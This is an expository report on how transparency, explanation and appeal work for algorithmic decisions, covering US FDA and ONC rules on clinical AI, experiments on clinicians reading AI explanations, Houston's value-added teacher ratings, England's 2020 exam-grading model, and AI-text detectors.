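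If software counts as a medical device, its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

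The FDA's current interpretation is in its guidance on clinical decision support software, dated 6 January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists whether the professional can independently evaluate the output among the factors the FDA considers when assessing software. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer who ignores it risks the FDA treating the product as an unapproved device.

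The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and which inputs it needs. They should explain the algorithm's logic and methods in plain language, describe the data behind it well enough for a clinician to judge whether their own patients are similar, and report the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and warn of missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is proprietary.

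The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device, whatever information it shows the clinician, because a doctor who must act within minutes doesn't have time to review a recommendation independently. An earlier version of the guidance, from 2022, gave an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 version, such software generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the rest of the test. Doctors who use such a tool have no alternatives to compare, so they depend more on being able to review the basis for its recommendation.

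Whether a neural network can pass depends on what "the basis" means. Suppose a program recommends halving a drug dose because the patient's kidney function is below the threshold in a guideline. A doctor can check the guideline and the test result, and reject the advice if either is wrong. If a neural network recommends the same dose after processing 200 values from the patient's record, the developer can describe the training data and report how well the network did in trials, but the doctor can't follow how those values led to this dose.

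The FDA doesn't rule out machine learning, and a developer could supply, for a neural network, every document the agency recommends. That would arguably satisfy the guidance, but the doctor would still be relying on the network's track record, which is close to what the law was meant to prevent. Listing the most influential inputs might not help either, because methods such as SHAP can identify the wrong ones.

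A language model might meet this requirement more easily. If it recommends the lower dose and quotes the guideline, the doctor can check the recommendation against the guideline even though nobody can trace how the model produced it. The law requires a basis for the recommendation that the doctor can review, but this basis need not accurately describe the model's computation. This approach depends on having a source to quote and on the doctor opening it, so it works less well for a prediction such as "this patient will probably deteriorate tonight", which no guideline can confirm.

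Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but the FDA judges it as a device, mainly on evidence of how well it performs. The X-ray networks discussed above would fall into this group however well their outputs were explained. US law therefore requires a reviewable basis mostly where the FDA does not check performance, and it accepts performance data for the images and emergencies in which clinicians are least able to check the answer.

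### The rise and removal of the federal model card

ONC tried to give clinicians documents directly. Its certification programme for health record software is formally voluntary, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2023, the health department said the certification programme reached more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

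The HTI-1 rule, which ONC finalised in late 2023, added what the agency called an AI model card. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

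Less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) sets out the agency's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical knowledge to use the information, and no public evidence shows that even one had opened a source attribute.
- No research shows that the cards helped hospitals choose or use AI better, so the expected benefits had not appeared.
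- Companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without a card, which certified developers considered unfair.
- Removing the requirement would reduce costs and encourage innovation.

The first reason is plausible for a nurse in the middle of a shift, but a hospital's purchasing committee could use a card to reject a tool before any nurse saw it. The lack of research is also weak evidence, because there has hardly been time to collect data on hospitals' purchasing decisions.

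In its letter, California argued that hospitals wanted more information. Its attorney general began asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial algorithms. Many relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

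This shows demand for information, but not that the cards met that demand. People who join a coalition for responsible AI are likely to favour transparency, and rating information as important in a survey takes less effort than reading 31 entries about a sepsis score. California accepted that some providers might struggle with the cards, and suggested improving the cards rather than abolishing them.

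California's best example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their past healthcare as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less and received lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. As with Epic's billing codes, the problem was what the developer had chosen to predict. A card that plainly stated "predicts future cost" could have alerted a careful buyer, whereas a heat map or a list of influential inputs might have looked sensible.

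An obvious weakness of a card is that the developer writes it. Epic's documents had reported an AUROC well above the one Michigan found, and a card could have repeated Epic's figure. The entries on how Epic validated the model, and on which patients, would have been more useful to hospitals because they could have prompted hospitals to run their own tests.

ONC removed the requirement anyway. Its final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The original proposal would have cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule cuts 14, revises 7 and leaves 39 unchanged, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. The decision support criterion, one of the seven revised, no longer includes any source attributes for predictive tools or for simpler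 ones that apply published evidence. Developers of predictive tools also no longer have to meet its risk-management requirements.

ONC argues in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that a lighter programme will give developers more time for what providers need and providers more products to choose from. The health department expects to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost.

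Even though hospitals lose the federal model card, federal civil rights rules still require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. California warned that this would become much harder if vendors didn't have to disclose their tools' inputs. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, where it applies, FDA regulation.

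A large hospital group can insist on a model card in its contract. The Coalition for Health AI had already introduced its own version of the card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. Small rural hospitals are the most likely to lose from the change, because they have less bargaining power and probably nobody on staff to evaluate an algorithm.

### Assessing a medical AI as if it were a clinician

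HTI-1 was mainly about tools that produce a score or a category. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to document and test because users can type anything and may get a different answer each time. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA says on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance, even in draft, and does not propose any policy change.

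The paper's main idea comes from medical training. Examiners can't test a doctor on every future patient, so they test knowledge and reasoning on a sample, watch the doctor practise under supervision and reassess later. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for generative devices. Lawyers who spoke to MedTech Dive connected this approach to the devices' opacity. One of them, Levy Friedman, said regulators were moving past the point where "you can really see completely under the hood".

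The amount of evidence a device would need depends on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, but telling a patient how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the device only supplies information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive.

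The developer would first test the finished product on large sets of simulated cases. The FDA proposes ten areas of testing for the developer to choose from. Three concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency and indicates when it is uncertain. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. Two concern whether answers stay consistent when questions are rephrased and across patient groups, and the last covers agents that carry out tasks.

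The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on old patient records, in a hospital with its answers hidden from staff, or with actors playing patients. Clinicians could also judge its answers to real cases, and the riskiest devices might need a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start. After launch, the developer could repeat the tests and have independent clinicians review samples of the device's output. The FDA asks whether strong monitoring of this kind would justify accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale.

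None of the ten areas on Innolitics's list tests whether a device can explain how it reached an answer or calls for evidence from inside the model. The closest tests check whether the device expresses suitable confidence and whether how it communicates encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. These matter to a clinician deciding whether to trust an answer, but an examiner would assess them from the device's replies alone.

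The FDA addresses opacity in its proposals on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may know little about that model's training data. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model may also determine when the chatbot refuses to answer and which version is running.

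The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model, but it suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". Device makers could, with permission, cite this file in their applications without seeing trade secrets. Innolitics reports that the agency would like the file to cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, safeguards, audit logs and a commitment to announce updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions model cards as one way to supply such information.

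The file would therefore contain documents but give no access to the model's weights or activations. Unlike the cards that ONC abolished, it would be shown to FDA reviewers and not to clinicians. The FDA acknowledges that foundation-model developers have little incentive to take part. Healthcare is only one of many markets for a large AI company, which may not want to reveal its training data to win a few more medical customers.

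Updates are a more immediate problem, because the model's developer can change it without involving the device maker. Regular retesting would catch some of these changes, even if no one knew what had changed inside the model. It would help more if the developer committed to announcing updates, because the device maker could then retest before patients used the new version.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, and they differed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported rigorous evaluation but objected to broad claims of "competency". It wanted developers to test particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where a device is and isn't reliable. It also warned that the two-part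 risk scale lacks clear criteria, so two reviewers might classify the same device differently.

Outside the formal comments, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argued that the proposed tests are mostly familiar methods under new names. She thought the FDA had skipped the question of how a developer should specify what a generative device ought to do before anyone sets a pass mark. She also doubted that the agency would accept less evidence in advance, because it had been reluctant to follow through on similar offers for other devices. Innolitics strongly favoured that trade, which would let its clients start earning revenue sooner.

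The Chamber's objection to "competency" seems right. A medical exam works for people partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. A student who can diagnose a rare immune disorder will rarely change the answer because someone has added "the answer is B" to the question, but the commercial models in Afolabi's experiment did so most of the time. The FDA's tests of consistency could include such misleading notes, but only if a test designer thinks of them. Testing particular tasks has the same limitation, though a developer who reports results task by task doesn't imply that success at one predicts success at another.

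### Whether clinicians catch errors when they see an explanation

The idea behind the legal test and the model card is that better-informed clinicians make better decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested one version of this idea in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and assigned 226 to see an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

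Each participant read descriptions of nine patients admitted with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. The explanations were heat maps over the patient's chest X-ray.

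Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

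The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval -2.7 to 7.2 points). The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the heat maps showed the biased model responding to irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians apparently didn't recognise this as evidence of an error. Ghassemi and her colleagues had feared something similar two years earlier. Jabbour called for better ways to tell clinicians why a model has made a particular decision.

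The experiment is a limited test of the regulators' assumption. The clinicians were answering a survey and couldn't examine a patient or call a colleague. A heat map is also a poor way to show that a model diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is old. A clinician might well have objected to that reasoning if it had been put in words, as the pneumonia researchers did when they read the rule about asthma. The legal test and the model card involve different information from a heat map, so the results weaken the general assumption more than they discredit either policy.

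Later studies have mostly asked an easier question, whether explanations improve accuracy overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) is a review that rated only 8 studies as having a low risk of bias. It describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The second increase wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the three versions in the same order, so practice or a second look could explain some of the gains.

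Written explanations may do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases. They were randomly assigned to work without help or with a language model's diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. The physicians who saw the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate. But each group had only 23 to 30 members, and a higher average doesn't show that the explanations helped physicians reject the model's mistakes. A persuasive explanation could help when the model is right but also lead physicians to accept its errors.

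*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment, found that clinicians were more accurate when the AI's advice came with explanations. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to agree with it would have raised their scores. The researchers recommend that future studies include AI errors.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), nineteen intensive-care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis at a hospital's training centre, where a researcher played the nurse. The doctors decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation, and could then change their decisions. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

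The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look appreciably longer at any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe. There was also no clear relationship between how long doctors looked at an explanation and how useful they said it was. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that doctors judged the advice mainly against what they already knew about the patient.

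## Computed teacher ratings in Houston and exam grades in England

A teacher or pupil who distrusts a computed rating has to persuade an official that it is wrong, whereas a doctor who distrusts a program's advice can examine the patient. Disputes over teachers' ratings in Houston and exam grades in England show how much seeing the model helps people challenge its results. Both models used ordinary statistics instead of neural networks, so an expert with the code and data could have followed every step.

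### How Houston rated its teachers

In the 2011-12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores improved. It licensed a program called EVAAS from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, which is meant to estimate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress.

In SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024), which covers a version of EVAAS used in Texas, growth depends on the difference between pupils' actual scores and the scores the model expected. In Houston, EVAAS compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas lists the five ratings based on this figure, from "well above" (2 or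 more) to "well below" (less than -2).

Suppose a teacher's pupils score 3 points below expectation on average, with a standard error of 1.5. The index is -3 / 1.5 = -2, so the rating is "below". If the pupils had scored 3.03 points below expectation, the index would have been -2.02 and the rating "well below". The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between -1.99 and -2.01.

The difference could affect whether a teacher kept their job. Pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years, 20 to 25 per cent of those teachers left each year.

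### Why teachers couldn't check their scores

Teachers could learn roughly how EVAAS worked. The district gave them an overview, and SAS offers a white paper on its statistical models. But SAS treated the code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

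Each score depended on a comparison with other teachers' pupils, so a teacher would have needed those pupils' results as well as the code to check it. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' reports.

An expert with the full code and data could have repeated the calculation, so complexity was not the main obstacle. Florida is more open. A Florida Department of Education rule sets out the formula for the state's value-added model, which attributes part of a pupil's unexpected progress to the teacher and part to the school. A teacher would still need the underlying data to check a score.

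### The court's decision and the settlement

Nine Houston teachers and their union sued the district, arguing in part that it had violated procedural due process. This constitutional rule requires a public body to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, which can include a job under contract. Teachers facing dismissal had a right to a hearing, but the plaintiffs argued that a hearing was of little use if teachers had no way to find errors in their scores.

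In May 2017 the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed this claim to go to trial. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeal court found it unfair that the controllers couldn't have the samples retested, even though they could question the laboratory's director. The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secret intact.

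The teachers lost their other claims, including that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be a rational way to judge them. Their own expert accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)* (2020), a study of more than 1,700 Houston teachers' results, found EVAAS about as valid and reliable as similar models, but possibly more biased by the mix of pupils in a school. A teacher who had confirmed that a score was correctly calculated could therefore still have had good reason to think it unfair.

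The district stopped using EVAAS in 2016 and settled the case in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

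Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, call the case a significant departure because earlier federal court challenges to value-added models had failed. Amrein-Beardsley had been an expert witness for the teachers. The case was settled, so no trial decided whether the district had broken the law.

### How Ofqual calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. These included GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities use to select students. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject.

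Earlier research suggested that teachers' estimates would be generous, and some schools were likely to be more generous than others. So in April and May, before schools submitted their estimates, Ofqual tested several models for adjusting them. The estimates submitted in June would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model Ofqual chose.

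For each A-level subject at each school, the model started with the grades of the previous three years' pupils. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than those earlier pupils had. For each grade, the formula was

P = c + r × (q - p)

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who achieved at least that grade. The share the model predicted from those pupils' GCSE results, using the national relationship between GCSEs and A levels, is p, and q is the same prediction for this year's pupils. The factor r reduced the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE results were missing.

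The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. Finally, they put pupils from all schools on a common scale and moved the grade boundaries to bring national results into line with expectations. They used the teachers' estimated grades only for small classes.

### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose a school has a class of 20 taking a subject this year. Another 60 pupils took it there over the past three years, and none got an A or A*. Priya, this year's best pupil, has GCSE results in the top 10% nationally. The results of the other 19, and of all 60 past pupils, fall between the 30th and 40th percentiles. Priya's teachers estimate that she would get an A* and rank her first.

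In the national table from Ofqual's worked example, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.1 per cent in the seventh tenth. Priya therefore raises the class's predicted share of A*s by (36.1 - 0.1) / 20 = 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for every grade, assuming no GCSE results are missing.

| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better (c) | Adjustment (q - p) | Prediction (P) | Pupils with this grade or better, out of 20 |
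| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 0% | +3.8 | 3.8% | 1 |
| B | 10% | +4.2 | 14.2% | 3 |
| C | 35% | +3.1 | 38.1% | 8 |
| D | 70% | +1.5 | 71.5% | 14 |
| E | 90% | +0.3 | 90.3% | 18 |

Each pupil is 5 per cent of the class, so the model awards one A* only if the prediction is at least 2.5 per cent. The prediction is 1.8 per cent, so Priya gets an A, unless the final adjustment of the national boundaries moves her up. If the exam boards had been unable to find her GCSE results, they would not have made the adjustment and she would have got a B.

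The pupils ranked 19th and 20th fail, even if their teachers expected both to pass, because 10 per cent of the school's past pupils failed.

Ofqual knew about the risk to pupils like Priya. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor said that the problem affected about 0.2 per cent of grades, but that Ofqual couldn't tell in advance which ones needed changing. It relied on appeals to correct them.

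Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that the model lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grade estimates, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. About two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered. Most changes were by a single grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90 per cent of grades to within one grade at schools with at least 10 pupils in the subject. The test assumed the ranking was correct, so it didn't show how well the model would work with teachers' rankings.

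### Why small classes did better

A few past results are a poor basis for predicting what the next pupils will achieve, so Ofqual gave teachers' estimates more weight in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of this year's entry and the total entry in the past years. Pupils got their teachers' estimates if the size was below 5, the model's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. With 6 pupils this year and 30 in the past three years, the size is 1 / (0.5/6 + 0.5/30) = 10, so the teachers' estimates and the model count equally.

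Because the estimates were generous, pupils in small classes gained. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to use the estimates alone, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, where 9 per cent of schools had such classes, the difference was 0.4 points. Ofqual could have compensated by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to those pupils.

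Small classes are common in private schools, where the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019. The share rose by 2.7 points at comprehensive schools and 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. Taylor acknowledged the problem and said Ofqual had known about it but had found no solution.

### Publication and reversal

Ofqual published a film and a factsheet about the model in July 2020. Its *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) told schools that it would hold back the precise details until results day, so that no school could work out its results early. Ofqual published those details with the A-level results on 13 August, in a report of more than 300 pages. Four days later, after widespread anger, the *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) announced that pupils would receive the higher of their teachers' estimate and the calculated grade.

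Publishing the grading method earlier might have helped. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society told Research Live that a lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students (*Statistics regulator to review exam results models*). In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation found that exam regulators across the UK had not published their full methods in advance or fully explained the models' limits, and that people had reviewed few individual results before release.

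Taylor doubted that a better algorithm or better communication would have made much difference, because pupils would not accept a lower grade for an exam they never had the chance to sit. He had an interest in blaming the task instead of the design, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned their models that summer. Since all four models used broadly similar information, their failure doesn't show that every possible model would have failed.

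The reversal also had drawbacks. According to Ofqual, the final share of A-level grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. The share rose by 17.1 points at private schools and 13.2 at comprehensives, widening the gap between them by 3.9 points. Under the model's grades, the gap would have widened by 2.7 points. Pupils like Priya got the grade their teachers expected, but schools that had estimated cautiously lost out to those that had estimated generously.

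### Checking, understanding and contesting

The two cases show that people may be able to check, understand or contest a decision without being able to do all three. Checking a decision means confirming that someone applied the method correctly to the right data. Understanding it means knowing how the method turns that data into a result. Contesting it requires grounds that the rules recognise and someone with the power to change the decision.

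| | Houston's teachers | England's pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the result | No, because the code and much of the data were closed | Partly, with their school's help, after results day |
| Understand the method | In outline | In detail, but only from results day |
| Contest the decision | At a hearing, but without the means to show an error | Only through their school, on limited grounds |

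Priya could have followed every line of her calculation and found no mistake. Ofqual's *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs* (2020) let schools appeal if the model had misjudged unusually able pupils, but Priya could not have appealed herself. According to guidance on MP Caroline Ansell's website, a school could not appeal merely because it disagreed with the model.

The pupils ranked 19th and 20th had even less basis for a challenge. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) told students that they could not appeal against their teachers' estimate or ranking, though they could complain of bias or ask their school to check for clerical errors. One reason was that moving one pupil up the ranking would move others down, and they would then need a chance to appeal too. Houston's district had given a similar reason for not correcting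 individual scores. When results depend on comparisons between people, letting one person contest theirs can be unfair to the rest unless someone reviews the whole group.

### If a neural network had calculated the grades

The Office for Statistics Regulation considers the lessons from England's exam grading relevant to machine learning and AI as well. A neural network might have made individual results easier to check. If it graded each pupil from that pupil's own record, an auditor with the right version could rerun it without other pupils' data and check whether the grade matched.

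The grade would be much harder to understand if a network trained on past results had calculated it. Anyone can see that Priya missed an A* because 1.8 per cent is less than 2.5 per cent. The network might mark her down for the same reason, but no single line of its calculation would show this. Removing the school's past results from its inputs might not help, because it could infer them from something else, such as her postcode.

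Priya would therefore need an experiment to find grounds for an appeal. An auditor could replace her school's past results with those of a stronger school, change nothing else, and see whether her grade rose. She would need a right to have this test run and, to appeal on the basis of it, a rule that her grade should not depend on how earlier pupils at her school had done.

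## AI-text detectors and automated essay graders

Neural networks already estimate whether a language model wrote a student's essay (detectors) and what mark the essay deserves (graders). A student who disputes either result is in a similar position to Priya, except that Priya could follow the calculation behind her grade.

### How a detector scores an essay

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, record the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and combine the probabilities into a figure called perplexity:

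perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(-1/n)

Suppose the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. With probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 100. Language models tend to write predictable text, so low perplexity counts as evidence that a text was written by AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies through a text.

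Other detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers. Their developers collect many texts by people and by AI, then train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network learns from these texts which cues to use, so the developers don't have to specify them.

Neither kind of score gives a student much to examine. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, told The College Fix that a person can look at a traditional plagiarism report and verify or dismiss its findings, but can't do this with an AI detector. A plagiarism report puts a passage next to its supposed source, so a teacher can see whether the student copied it or used a common phrase, while a detector has no source to show. Even a full list of word probabilities would not help much, because the detector could calculate the perplexity correctly and still be wrong about the author, since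 people also write predictable sentences.

### From biased detectors to better ones

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested AI-text detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the eighth-graders' essays.

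The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, but flagged more of the American essays after it simplified their wording.

The leading commercial detectors now do much better on text written entirely by people. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined applications to a US master's programme in public policy. They treated any flag on an essay submitted before ChatGPT's release as a mistake. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8 per cent of the applicants from that period, and Pangram from 0.3 per cent. They found no sign that international applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

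Those figures count only Pangram's "AI" verdicts and GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's less confident verdicts and its "mixed" label, its error rate per essay rose about tenfold. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation therefore can't rely on the lower figure.

Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 pre-2022 passages by established writers. It also tested them on AI-written passages, some from a simple prompt and others from a prompt that included five samples of an author's work and asked for the same style.

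| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages wrongly flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages from a simple prompt missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages imitating an author missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

A student could use the imitation method by giving a model a few old essays. The method worked best for scientific writing, where the detectors missed 24 to 29 per cent of the AI passages. Even with 0 errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be about 0.6 per cent, or somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 authors.

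Free detectors vary much more in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) tested 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The share each detector wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Four methods based on simple word statistics flagged almost all the manuscripts, while Binoculars, which compares the predictions of different language models, flagged almost none.

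Park and colleagues also tested a professionally edited version of each manuscript. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. The author and content were the same, so these detectors were responding partly to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, though there is no obvious way this would favour one detector over another.

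The commercial detectors in a University of Chicago study lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that the study's open-source detector misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text. A school therefore needs to know which detector and version a teacher used, and on how much text.

### How often a flag is right

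When most students are honest, many of a detector's alarms can be false, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 80 of them. If it also flags 80 of the 900 human-written essays, half of its alarms are false.

| False-positive rate | Honest students flagged, out of 900 | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
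| 1% | 9 | 89 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 125 | 64% |

If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would catch 16 of them. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so only 62 per cent of its flags would be correct.

An honest student who submits 30 essays to a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 - 0.99³⁰), if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style doesn't change much from one essay to the next. The detector would then falsely flag fewer students, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly, and a university might mistake the repetition for proof.

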